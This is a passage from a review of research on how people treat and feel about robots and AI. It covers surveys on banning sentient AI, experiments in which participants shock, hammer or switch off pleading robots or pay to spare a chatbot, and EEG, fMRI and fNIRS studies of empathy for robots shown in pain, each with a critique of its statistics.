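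People can consistently support both treating sentient AI with respect and banning its development, just as someone may want to stop the breeding of flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe and still be kind to those dogs. Some may oppose building sentient AI out of concern for the AI, while others may be afraid of it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14% disagreed. Pauketat, summarizing work on the AIMS survey, reports that perceived risk predicts support for strict regulation, including bans on sentient AI, as does trust in government, in the AI industry and in AI systems. Support for a ban is therefore a poor measure of either high or low moral concern for AI.

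Support for restrictions also depends on how researchers ask. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. But 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31% disagreed. Among the AI researchers surveyed, 17% agreed that developers should never build them, and 59% disagreed.

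Fear of AI and moral concern for it do not seem to be opposites. In the 2021 survey, positive emotions predicted whether people would include AI in considerations of fairness, but perceived threat and negative emotions did not. In late 2024, the census-matched sample scored higher than the Prolific sample on moral concern, as well as on perceived threat and caution about sentient AI. Some of this difference may come from a tendency to agree with survey statements, which would raise both fear and concern. People may also see a machine with a mind as more capable of both causing harm and suffering it.

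## What people do when asked to hit, switch off or hurt a machine

Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they support protection for AI, but behavioural experiments are more demanding. Since 2005, researchers have told participants to shock a robot, smash it or switch it off, and have recorded how far they went or how long they waited. In a more recent experiment, participants had to give up money to spare a chatbot.

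### Electric shocks

The earliest experiment was based on the obedience studies that psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the 1960s. Milgram's participants taught a man pairs of words and gave him an electric shock for every mistake, each stronger than the last. The man was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain and eventually begged them to stop. An experimenter urged anyone who hesitated to continue. In a version where the man sat close to the participant, 40% continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

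Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, replaced the actor in Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot. Their 20 participants, all students or employees of Eindhoven University of Technology, sat facing the robot with a console wired to it. The experimenter told them the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm sensitive to electricity. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder, and a synthesised voice played pleas based on Milgram's script, including complaints of pain.

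Every participant went to 450 volts, whereas Milgram's participants stopped at 315 volts on average. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people have fewer qualms about abusing robots than about abusing other people. That is very likely true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because it had no human comparison group and relied on figures Milgram had published decades earlier. Bartneck and Hu (2008) add in *Exploring the abuse of robots* that participants might have gone even further if the console had allowed it.

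Obedience does not show a lack of concern either. Milgram's obedient participants presumably knew that a man can feel pain. Bartneck and colleagues report that the Eindhoven participants seemed to pity the robot but gave in every time the experimenter pressed them to go on. Bartneck and Hu also describe a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues, in which 17 of 20 participants gave a computer-generated character the strongest shock. All the participants knew that neither the character nor the shocks were real. Those who could see and hear the character still tended to respond as if they were, according to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022).

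Every participant saw the robot display pain, so the experiment cannot show whether the display made people more reluctant to shock it. Testing that would have required a comparison group whose robot showed no pain.

### A hammer and a crawling toy

Christoph Bartneck, who led the shock experiment, next varied the robot's intelligence. In *Killing a Robot* (2006), he argued that people give more rights to more intelligent beings and treat dogs and cats better than ants. If they respond to robots in the same way, he predicted, they should be more hesitant to destroy an intelligent one.

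The robots in *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007) were Crawling Microbugs, cheap toys that use two light sensors to steer towards a light. On the "smart" setting, both sensors were fully sensitive and the robot headed for a torch. On the "stupid" setting, one sensor was less sensitive, so the robot veered to one side. In a pilot test, 16 students rated the stupid robot slightly higher in intelligence (4.38 versus 4.00 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant. The researchers then turned the weaker sensor down to its minimum, which made the robot wander more or less at random.

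In the main experiment, each of 25 students played with one robot for three minutes, believing that a computer was judging whether the robot had evolved enough intelligence. Every student was told it had not. The experimenter then handed over a hammer and told the student to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes. The experimenter repeated the order until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out.

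| Average result | "Stupid" robot (11 students) | "Smart" robot (14 students) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 2.50 | 3.63 | Yes (*p* = 0.006) |
| Number of blows | 9.64 | 3.36 | Yes (*p* = 0.045) |
| Number of pieces | 6.91 | 4.86 | No |

The stupid robot received nearly three times as many blows as the more intelligent one. The published statistics imply a *d* of roughly 0.86, but with only 25 people the margin of error is about 0.8 in either direction, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to very large. Both robots also scored below the middle of the intelligence scale, so the experiment only compared two levels of low intelligence.

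The number of blows is also hard to interpret. Students had to keep hitting the robot until it was "dead", so somebody who tapped it reluctantly might need more blows than somebody who hit it hard. Bartneck and colleagues note that a student who thought the robot was alive might have smashed it with a single stroke to spare it suffering, or might have used a series of gradually harder blows to limit the damage. The video recordings showed both patterns.

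The women's results show why the number of blows is hard to interpret. On average, the women struck more blows than the men (8.1 versus 4.8, not a significant difference), but they broke the robots into significantly fewer pieces and rated them as more intelligent. If many blows indicated low regard for a robot, the women would have shown less regard than the men for robots they considered more intelligent. The researchers think the women found the hammer harder to handle. They had not planned to analyse gender, and doing so left between five and nine people in each group. They could not test more people because the participants had destroyed all the robots.

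Hesitation would have been a better measure, but the researchers could not time it because a camera fault left most of the recordings without sound. Using the numbers of blows and pieces, they could identify which robot a student had faced in 76% of cases, which they compare with a 50% chance level. But 14 of the 25 students had the smart robot, so guessing "smart" every time would have been right in 56% of cases. The researchers also tested the prediction on the same cases they derived it from, which usually makes a prediction look better than it is.

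Bartneck and Hu, who reported the same data again in 2008, call the results an indication rather than solid proof. The students' remarks may be as informative as the numbers. Several felt sorry for the robot, and one called the task inhumane. Almost all the students giggled or laughed as they hit the robot, which the researchers compare with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants.

### Switching off a helpful partner

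In the follow-up, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) replaced the hammer with a dial and timed how long people took to turn it. They varied the robot's intelligence and agreeableness. Participants played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, as partners with the iCat, a 38-centimetre talking robot with a movable face. The intelligent iCat suggested good moves and the unintelligent one suggested poor moves. The agreeable iCat politely asked whether it could make a suggestion, while the disagreeable one insisted that it was its turn.

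Participants had read beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. After eight minutes the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie from another room, and the robot began to beg. Its speech slowed as participants turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to the paper, participants were alone with the robot, nobody urged them any further, and they could leave it on. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* says instead that a scientist stood by and forced them to comply.

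All the participants switched the machine off. The researchers analysed data from 38 of the 49 participants, excluding seven because a software error repeated the same puzzle and four because of other irregularities. The table shows the average time from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor advice | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
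| Good advice | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

The robot's intelligence and agreeableness each made people hesitate significantly longer (*p* = 0.048 and 0.015), with effect sizes of about *d* = 0.67 and 0.83 and a margin of error of about 0.66 on each. Intelligence seems to have mattered mainly when the robot was also agreeable, but the experiment was too small to establish this. The 34.5-second figure comes from eight people whose times varied widely (standard deviation 23 seconds), so one or two slow participants could have raised it considerably.

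Gratitude might explain the effect of intelligence. Bartneck and colleagues cite Reeves and Nass, who observed that people give more help to a computer that has worked hard for them. Participants may have felt that an iCat that had helped solve the puzzle deserved something in return. Enjoyment does not explain the effect, since participants liked playing more when the robot gave poor advice.

### Did intelligent behaviour look like life?

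Bartneck and colleagues think the results of these two experiments arise because intelligent behaviour makes a robot seem alive, and people are reluctant to kill what seems alive. The results could instead be taken at face value, as support for the view that intelligence gives a machine some moral standing of its own.

There is some reason to think the crawling robots seemed alive to people. Bartneck and Hu cite research in which people saw simple shapes on a screen as alive, especially if the shapes changed direction, avoided obstacles or pursued goals. A toy that heads for a torch pursues a goal in much the same sense. Bartneck and Hu also cite the psychologist Jean Piaget, who found that young children think everything that moves is alive, and that older children think this only of things that move without being pushed. But by the older children's rule, the wandering robot should also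 have seemed alive, because nobody was pushing it.

This explanation is less convincing for the iCat. The intelligent and unintelligent versions differed in the quality of their advice, and nothing in the paper suggests that their faces or voices differed. The researchers argue that gratitude implies perceived life, because sparing a helpful robot makes sense only if being switched off is bad for it, which requires it to be alive to some degree. But people also keep an old car running because it has served them well, without thinking that it is alive.

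Neither experiment measured whether the robot seemed alive. In the hammer paper, Bartneck and colleagues say they added a questionnaire on this to the switching-off study, but the published results of that study do not include one. The switching-off paper instead uses hesitation as its measure of how alive the robot seemed, so hesitation cannot also be evidence that people hesitate because a robot seems alive. Bartneck and Hu acknowledge that their account is speculation, offered to stimulate discussion.

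Bartneck and Hu also consider a simpler explanation, that people may be more careful with a smarter robot because it looks more expensive, as they would be with a Fabergé egg compared with a chocolate one. They reply that somebody about to kill a horse thinks about taking a life before the price, but this assumes that people regard the robot as they would a horse, which is the point in dispute.

Even if the smart robots seemed more alive, they may not have seemed more able to suffer. People know that grass is alive and still mow it without guilt. The early experiments neither varied nor measured how much people thought the robots could feel, so they provide little evidence about this.

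### A name and a past

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) varied what people knew about a robot without changing its abilities. The 101 participants observed a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that looks and moves like an insect. The experimenter then gave them a mallet and told them to strike the toy. The Hexbug moved around for some participants and stayed still for others.

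Some participants first read a short story about "Frank", a friendly but easily distracted Hexbug who likes to play, whose favourite colour is red, and who has been excited since playing with other bugs. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since, and the rest read no story.

| Group | Average hesitation |
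|---|---|
| No story | 3.53 seconds |
| Story about Frank | 5.44 seconds |
| Story about the object's past | 6.06 seconds |

Each story made participants hesitate longer, but the effects were barely significant (*p* < 0.045 and *p* < 0.047). Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so require less evidence to reach significance. Neither result would have been significant in a standard two-tailed test. The evidence was stronger when the Hexbug stayed still. Participants who had read a story then waited 6.45 seconds, compared with 2.58 seconds for the others (*p* < 0.004). When the Hexbug moved, the stories made little difference.

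Movement had no significant effect on hesitation overall (4.84 seconds with movement, 5.13 without), which counts against the idea that people hesitate because a robot looks alive. Darling and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Some participants disliked insects and may have been keener to hit a Hexbug that scuttled. Others may have been disappointed that a robot with an interesting backstory moved so simply.

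The story about Frank describes the toy as friendly and excited, while the other story attributes no feelings to it and worked at least as well. That would be surprising if perceived feeling were responsible. But participants did not rate how much the Hexbug could feel or think, and those who read the other story may well have imagined that its odd behaviour came from a frightened or damaged creature.

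Darling and colleagues also examined whether hesitation reflects empathy. After the task, participants completed a questionnaire on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those who scored in the upper half hesitated for 6.39 seconds on average, compared with 3.55 seconds for those in the lower half. Among participants whose Hexbug stayed still, empathic concern was moderately correlated with hesitation if they had read a story (rank correlation 0.37), but not if they hadn't (−0.12).

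The link between compassion and longer hesitation is better evidence of concern for the robot than hesitation alone, because compassion is no obvious reason to worry more about breaking an expensive device. But compassionate people may also take more care with other people's property, including a toy that the lab has apparently kept for months. Two other traits, personal distress and a tendency to identify with fictional characters, had no significant relation to hesitation.

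### A robot that objects

Horstmann and colleagues (2018) used Nao, a small humanoid robot, to test whether people would hesitate to switch off a robot that protested. Participants did tasks with Nao that they believed were meant to improve its learning algorithms, and experimenters then asked them to switch it off. Slashdot's *new study finds its harder to turn off a robot* reports that in about half of the sessions Nao said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 refused (30%). The other 30 took about twice as long, on average, to switch it off as those who heard no protest.

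No participant had refused to switch off the iCat, even though it also begged. If each of the 38 had had a 30% chance of refusing, the probability that all would comply would have been about one in a million, so chance does not explain the gap. The preparation might explain it, because the iCat participants had read before the game that they would have to switch the robot off, and some may have made up their minds before it spoke.

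The researchers expected that an objecting robot would seem to have feelings and thoughts of its own, and that acting against its will would seem wrong. Nao's protest combined fear of the dark, which suggests a capacity to feel, with a refusal to be switched off, which suggests a will and so is closer to autonomy. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two people responded to. Part of the delay may also have been time spent listening to the protest.

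The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that, among the 85 participants, the pleas worked better after an impersonal interaction than after a friendly one. In the Mastermind experiment, by contrast, people waited longer before switching off the more agreeable iCat. Perhaps an outburst of fear is more startling from a robot that had been businesslike, and startled people take longer to act. Both samples were small, so either finding could also be due to chance.

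### What people say they were thinking

Most of these studies infer why people hesitate from how long they hesitate, but Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked participants directly. People in Glasgow aged 18 to 83 spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. They drew it, watched it pretend to vacuum and play the saxophone, and answered its questions about a shopping list. Later the experimenter gave each of them safety goggles and a metal mallet, explained that Pepper would break but be easy to repair, and asked them to hit it hard on the head once.

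The experimenter stopped participants once they stood up to do it, and then interviewed them. Only three of the 65 people in the final sample refused. Riddoch and Cross grouped the answers by theme, and one person could mention several.

| Reason for hesitating or not wanting to hit Pepper | Participants (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the request | 30 |
| Dislike of destroying property in general | 30 |
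| The robot's cost | 25 |
| Waste | 19 |
| Surprise at, or attention to, the mallet | 18 |
| A feeling of connection with Pepper | 16 |
| Worry that Pepper might react | 13 |
| Unequal power, as if hitting a child or an animal | 9 |
| Pepper had done nothing to deserve it | 5 |

Only the last few rows suggest any concern for Pepper, and even these are ambiguous, because some of those who worried about a reaction feared that Pepper would scream and others that it would hit back. Much of the hesitation had nothing to do with the robot's welfare, and five people were excited at the chance to smash something supposedly shatterproof.

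Thirty-three people spoke of Pepper as having a social presence, a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Calling a robot "she" does not imply that it can be hurt, so this total does not show how many people thought Pepper could feel pain. Only 16 people felt a connection with Pepper, so Riddoch and Cross concluded that seeing human qualities in a robot and feeling attached to it do not always go together.

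Twenty-four people said they knew Pepper was a machine, but hitting it still seemed wrong or made them anxious. Many thought this was because they had talked with Pepper, although it had only asked simple questions and given scripted replies. One participant wondered why hitting Pepper should be any different from smashing a computer.

The interviews also show that compliance reveals little about whether people wanted to hit the robot. Thirty-seven participants said they had not wanted to hit Pepper but agreed because they thought it was an essential part of the experiment. Thirty-one were relieved when they didn't have to.

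People gave these explanations afterwards, to the person who had just tricked them, and some may have been embarrassed to admit pity for a machine. The lead researcher did most of the coding, and a second coder independently checked only about a tenth of the interviews. An introductory video had described Pepper as four years old, which may have encouraged people to compare it to a child.

### Condemning abuse and committing it

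In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of violent and abusive acts, identical except that the victim was either a human or a robot. Participants rated how morally acceptable each act was, how violent and abusive it was, and whether the attacker intended harm. Ratings of moral acceptability did not differ significantly between human and robot victims.

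This contrasts sharply with the shock experiment, in which every participant did to a robot what most of Milgram's participants refused to do to a man in the same room. Viewers could condemn the attacker without defying anybody, whereas the shock participants would have had to refuse an experimenter who was supervising them. Viewers may also have been judging the attacker's character, which can look equally bad whoever the victim is. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that people consider the two kinds of abuse equally wrong, because a real difference may have gone undetected.

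### Paying to spare a chatbot

Allen and Caviola's AI Harm Game uses an AI without a robot body, and participants must give up money to avoid harming it. *Moral Concern for AI*, a preprint posted before peer review, reports the latest version. Its 498 American participants each played three rounds with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. In every round they could harm the AI for a small bonus, and it then produced a vivid simulation of suffering. If they turned the bonus down, it produced expressions of gratitude.

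Participants generally doubted that AIs can suffer, yet on average they harmed the AI in only 1.4 of the three rounds (47%). They became less willing to harm it in later interactions. Women and older people were more reluctant, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing.

An earlier version, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, reports that 394 people recruited through Prolific harmed ChatGPT-4 in an average of 1.8 of the three rounds, or 60% of the time. They took the money more often than not, so "reluctance" describes only part of what they did. As in the later version, most participants still maintained that AIs cannot truly feel, even after reading lengthy descriptions of pain. The lower rate of harm in the later version might suggest that GPT-4o was better at arousing sympathy, but each version used a single model, and the participants may also have differed.

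The averages don't show how many people held back. An average of 1.4 could mean that 47% of participants harmed the AI every time and the rest never did, or that nearly everyone harmed it once or twice. In the first case, about half of the participants would have had a firm objection, and in the second, most would have had a mild one.

The result fits the social-reflex account well, because many people treated the AI as if it could suffer while saying that it could not. But the AI displayed suffering to everyone who harmed it, and the reported results include no comparison with an AI that reacted neutrally, so it is unclear how much of the restraint the display caused. Some people may dislike choosing any option labelled as harm, whatever the target.

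Perceived feeling could also have a small effect even among sceptics. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI suffers would count as a sceptic, but could still reasonably turn down a few cents to avoid that risk.

### Other reasons for holding back

Fear of breaking something expensive is the most obvious explanation for people's hesitation other than moral concern, and the Glasgow interviews show that it is common. It explains hesitation over Pepper well but is a poor explanation for hesitation over a toy like the Hexbug. It cannot explain hesitation in the AI Harm Game, where nothing breaks. Reluctance to waste something may explain more cases than fear of the cost. Participants paired with the iCat had read that the study was meant to develop the robot's personality, so erasing that personality would also have destroyed somebody's work.

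An experimenter's presence can make people more or less likely to comply. Under pressure, every participant in the shock experiment obeyed, and the Glasgow volunteers agreed to hit a robot that they did not want to hit. But someone who suspects a test of character may hesitate to look decent. Four of the Glasgow participants wondered whether the task was a test of their morality, and three recalled Milgram's experiment. Removing the experimenter from the room, as in the switching-off experiment, reduces the pressure, but participants may still think about who will see the recording.

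Even when nobody is watching, people may spare a pleading machine to protect their self-image, because they do not want to be the kind of person who ignores a plea. This would explain why selfish participants harmed the AI more often, but so would a lack of concern for others. An experiment could separate the two explanations by offering participants an excuse, such as letting a coin toss decide whether the AI is harmed. People who care about the AI should still prefer to spare it, while people who care mainly about their self-image might choose the coin toss.

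People may spare a machine because its display of distress makes them uncomfortable, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from concern. Someone who harms GPT-4o has to read a long account of its agony, and someone who switches off Nao has to do it while the robot begs. Turning down the bonus or leaving the robot on avoids this, just as turning down the volume of a distressing film does. Harmful choices declined over the rounds, which fits this explanation because many participants had by then seen the display that followed a harmful choice. The display could also have made them take the AI's suffering more seriously.

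Researchers could test this by letting some participants harm the AI without seeing its response. People who only want to avoid the display should then take the money, so if participants still refuse it, discomfort at the display cannot be their main reason. The experiment would be more informative if it also included an AI that displayed great intelligence but no distress, because none of these studies has varied displayed suffering and displayed intelligence separately.

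## Emotional, bodily and brain responses to robots shown in pain

Someone who spares a pleading machine may only want to avoid an unpleasant display. Researchers have also studied how people respond to such displays when they don't have to harm or spare anything. Participants see films or pictures of a robot that seems to be in pain, while researchers record their reported feelings, sweating or brain responses. Most of these experiments also show a human in pain for comparison.

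### What the instruments record

Chin, Haring and Kim (2023), in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, note that researchers consider brain measurements less open to bias than questionnaires. People can hide their pity for a robot from an interviewer more easily than they can change their brain activity. But these methods record physical changes, so researchers have to infer the feelings behind them.

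| Method | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises as the sweat glands become active | Shows arousal, but not whether the person is upset, excited or amused |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage at electrodes on the scalp, from one millisecond to the next | Shows when the brain responds much better than where |
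| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, an indirect sign of nerve-cell activity | Blood takes seconds to respond, and participants must lie still in a scanner |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, using light that passes through the skull | Does not reach deeper regions |

Chin, Haring and Kim describe an fMRI experiment by Singer and colleagues that many later studies build on. Participants sometimes received an electric shock and sometimes knew that their romantic partner was receiving one. Both situations activated the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions researchers now associate with empathy for pain. Later experiments mostly replaced the partner with photographs, for example of a knife cutting a finger and of a knife lying beside it.

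The pain effect is the difference between the response to a painful picture and the response to a harmless one. To find out whether people respond to a robot's pain as they do to a human's, researchers have to compare the pain effects for robots and humans, not the overall responses. Suppose that the signal for human hands is 10 for harmless pictures and 14 for painful ones, while the signal for robot hands is 6 and 10. Human hands produce a stronger signal for both kinds of picture, but the pain effect is 4 for human and robot hands alike.

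### Films of a tortured dinosaur

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, used the Pleo, the toy dinosaur from the Geneva workshop. Participants watched one film of people treating a Pleo kindly and another of people torturing it. The friendly film showed people hugging and tickling the robot, according to Fox News' *Humans show empathy for robots*. Some participants had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and the others had never seen one. There were 40 participants, according to a 2013 press release, *Humans feel empathy for robots*.

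The torture film produced more physiological arousal than the friendly one. Participants also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after it, and expressed concern for the robot. Another team repeated the experiment and found that viewers made facial muscle movements associated with unpleasantness more often during the torture film.

The arousal alone would be weak evidence of pity, because a violent film with distressing noises can make people sweat whatever they think of the victim. The self-reports are better evidence, since participants said they felt concern for the robot itself. But they watched both films and could probably guess which one was meant to upset them.

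Playing with a Pleo beforehand made no difference, which casts some doubt on whether brief play caused the reluctance in the Geneva workshop. However, participants there had to hurt the robots themselves.

*Facing Social Robots*, Menne's dissertation, compared reactions to films of three robots. When people mistreated the robots, Pleo drew the most pity, empathy and sadness, followed by Reeti, which has human-like features, and then the Roomba vacuum cleaner. This order resembles the ratings of real machines, in which a robot puppy received the most moral concern and Roomba the least. Robots that expressed emotion drew stronger reactions than those that did not.

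Chin, Haring and Kim cite earlier research in which people empathised more with human-like robots than with mechanical-looking ones. But human likeness cannot be the whole explanation, because Menne's participants pitied the animal-like Pleo more than Reeti. The Pleo's cries and squirming may matter more than human likeness, or people may pity a small animal more readily than something resembling an adult.

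None of these film studies varied how intelligent the robot seemed. Two other experiments in the review by Chin, Haring and Kim come closer to testing the effect of apparent intelligence, but neither settles the question. In one, a robot showed some intelligence and then expressed fear of losing its memory because of a fault. People empathised with it more when it was physically present than when it appeared on a screen, but every version combined intelligence with fear. In the other, a robot's perceived agency affected how much people empathised with it when it was punished. "Agency" has several meanings in this literature, so this result may not concern planning or self-control.

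### One brain scan study, summarised in opposite ways

Rosenthal-von der Pütten's team then scanned 14 people with fMRI. They first reported the study in a short conference paper, *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (2013), and published it in full in 2014. According to Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the films showed somebody coddling or torturing a human in green, a small green robot or a green box. The mistreated robot cried and made choking sounds. The box served as a comparison because nobody would expect it to feel pain.

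| Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Human and robot, affectionate films | No difference in brain activity |
| Human and robot, violent films | Similar activity in limbic structures (regions linked to emotion), but also differences that suggest more concern for the human |
| Robot and box | No significant difference, according to The Verge's *Humans feel empathy for robots, study shows* |
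| Feelings that participants reported | More distress over the mistreated human than over the mistreated robot |

Papers that cite the study disagree about what it found for the violent films. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) say that violence towards a human produced significantly more activity in the right limbic system than violence towards a robot. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, also report more activity for the human, but in the right putamen, a structure deep in the brain. Manzi, Di Dio and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Activate Me?*, say that violence towards humans and robots produced no differences in areas of emotional resonance. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, say in their introduction that the violent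 films produced different activity for humans and robots, but in their discussion that neither type of film did.

In the original reports, brain activity in many regions was similar for the human and the robot, which is probably why some summaries mention only the similarity. But it differed when the films were violent, and the researchers interpreted the differences as greater concern for the human. Rosenthal-von der Pütten told IEEE Spectrum, for *Brain scans show humans feel for robots*, that the similarity surprised her team because they had expected much weaker responses to the robot.

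Most summaries understate the importance of the comparison with the box. If similar brain activity for a human and a robot meant that people felt equally for both, then the lack of a significant difference between the robot and the box would mean that they felt equally for a robot and a box, which few people would accept. With only 14 participants, the study could have missed real differences in either comparison. The films of violence may also have had similar effects because viewers were reacting to the attacker, who behaves alarmingly whatever the target.

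### Knives, fingers and the P3 wave

In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) showed 15 students, 12 of them men, photographs of human and robot hands in seven everyday situations. The pictures were either painful, such as a knife cutting a finger, or harmless, such as the knife a short distance away. Each picture appeared for half a second. Single EEG responses are very noisy, so they averaged more than 100 for each type of picture.

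Suzuki and colleagues were most interested in the P3, a positive wave that in this experiment ran from 350 to 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Earlier studies had found a larger P3 when people saw others in pain. They analysed its rising and falling phases separately.

| Phase of the P3 | Pain effect, human hands | Pain effect, robot hands | Difference between the two pain effects |
|---|---|---|---|
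| Rising (350–500 ms) | Significant (*p* = 0.018) | Not significant (*p* = 0.381) | Not significant (*p* = 0.079) |
| Falling (500–650 ms) | Significant for both kinds of hand together (*p* < 0.001) | Same test | Not significant (*p* = 0.176) |

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people respond to a robot's pain much as they do to a human's, but that the response begins more weakly. They suggest that it is harder to take a robot's perspective. The claim that the response begins more weakly depends on the rising phase, where the pain effect was significant for human hands but not for robot hands. This doesn't show that the two effects differ, because one result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other outside it by chance. The direct test of the difference, in the last column, missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution.

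The clearest difference between the human and robot hands came slightly earlier, between 300 and 350 milliseconds. Painful pictures of robot hands produced a larger wave than painful pictures of human hands, and the two pain effects differed significantly (*p* < 0.001). The researchers think this may reflect how unnatural it looks for a knife to cut a robot, in which case part of the brain's response to "robot pain" is surprise.

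The pictures also differed in ways unrelated to pain. The robot hand was larger and had less colour contrast than the human hand, and in a separate test people took longer to judge whether a picture of it was painful. Suzuki and colleagues argue that poor visibility should affect earlier brain responses and not the P3. They add that their robot hand was shaped like a human one, so people might respond less to a robot hand without fingers.

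After the recording, participants rated how much pain the hand seemed to feel and how unpleasant the picture was. Both ratings were higher for painful pictures, and the increase was larger for human hands than for robot hands. The P3 did not clearly show this difference. Participants who scored higher on empathy questionnaires did not have a significantly larger pain effect in their brain responses.

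Chang and colleagues (2021) also used EEG and pictures of human and mechanical hands, but they studied functional connectivity, meaning how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. Chin and colleagues cite the study as evidence on responses to robot pain but do not describe its results.

### Five days with a robot

Unfamiliarity might explain why people respond less strongly to robots than to humans. Cross and colleagues tested this by giving participants a robot to take home. They registered their hypothesis and main analyses in advance so that they could not later choose whichever analysis gave the best result.

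The robot, Cozmo, is a palm-sized toy with a small screen for a face. It recognises people, plays games and shows emotions that depend on how a game is going. The researchers scanned 26 students, asked them to spend at least half an hour a day with Cozmo for five days, and then scanned them again. The students spent 192 minutes with it on average. Six spent less than the planned minimum of two hours, but leaving them out did not change the results.

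During each scan, participants watched ten-second films of a woman or a Cozmo robot with wires attached to the head. A light came on, and the woman or robot reacted as if to a painful or pleasant electric current. In one film the robot rolled quickly backwards, tilted its eyes downwards and raised its arms. No current flowed in any film, and the woman was an actor.

The analysis relied on repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less to something when it is repeated. If the brain processes human pain and robot pain in the same way, a film of a robot in pain should produce a weaker response when it follows a film of a human in pain. Cross and colleagues predicted that this reduction would grow once participants knew Cozmo better.

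They examined seven brain regions known as the "pain matrix" and found no such growth. Participants' ratings of how intense the robot's reactions seemed did not rise either. Across both sessions, the median rating was 2.6 out of 5 for the robot and 3.9 for the woman. Participants also felt no closer to Cozmo, with a median score of 3 out of 7 before and after. In one of the regions, on both sides of the brain, activity increased less for the robot than for the woman, but the researchers say this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

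Neither ten minutes with a Pleo nor five days with a Cozmo increased empathy. Manzi and colleagues suggest that exposure has the opposite effect, because people respond to robots as if they were alive at first and then learn their limits, but the Cozmo ratings did not fall. Five days may be too short for a lasting bond, and fewer than 12% of Cozmo's signals at home were clearly positive or clearly negative. The Cozmo study also had no comparison group without a robot, so it cannot separate the effect of living with Cozmo from the effect of seeing the same films again.

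### Needles in faces

To test a wider range of robots, Chin and colleagues edited photographs of ten human faces and ten robot faces, all with neutral expressions, to show a needle piercing the face. First, 63 people online described what the person or robot in each picture was feeling. "Pain" was the most common answer for pictures with a needle, given 179 times for robots and 167 times for humans. "Fear" and "hurt" were also more frequent for robots. This does not show that the respondents thought robots could feel, because the question asked them to name a feeling and gave them little reason to say there wasn't one, although some wrote "broken".

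In the main experiment, 39 students rated the pain of each pictured face from 1 (no pain) to 5 (a lot of pain) while an fNIRS cap recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. Faces with a needle received higher pain ratings than faces without one (*p* < 0.001), and human faces higher ratings than robot faces (*p* = 0.002).

The needle raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount for human and robot faces (*p* = 0.997 for the difference), so the second result is not evidence that people thought the needle hurt humans more. Participants apparently saw more pain in human faces than in robot faces with or without the needle.

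The brain recordings showed no significant difference between humans and robots, or between faces with and without a needle. Chin and colleagues describe this as a discrepancy between brain and behaviour. They suggest several reasons, including that the pictures were subtle, that the faces varied widely and that they recorded only from the prefrontal cortex, not from the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex.

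The recordings did not change even when a needle was shown piercing a human face, so they are not evidence that people respond equally to a robot's pain and a human's.

Chin and colleagues also looked for links between brain activity and scores on four empathy scales. At one location, students who scored high on personal distress, the tendency to feel anxious when others are in trouble, showed more activity for faces with a needle and less for faces without, whether the faces were human or robot. At a second location, a similar link appeared only for human faces with a needle, and only in one of the two blood signals.

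These links could be due to chance. Four scales, 20 recording channels, two blood signals and three ways in which a scale could alter the response make 480 tests. The researchers corrected for the number of channels, using a threshold of 0.0025, but not for the number of scales or signals. If there were no real links, about one of the 480 tests would still be expected to pass that threshold, and two did.

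Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Do we empathize humanoid robots and humans in the same way?*, combined fMRI with EEG and used faces with pained expressions. Chin and colleagues report that this study found a difference for humanoid robots in the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that helps people work out what others think. The cap Chin and colleagues used did not cover this region. Wu and colleagues used less varied faces than Chin and colleagues did, with humans of a single racial background and one humanoid robot.

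### Why finding no difference does not show equal empathy

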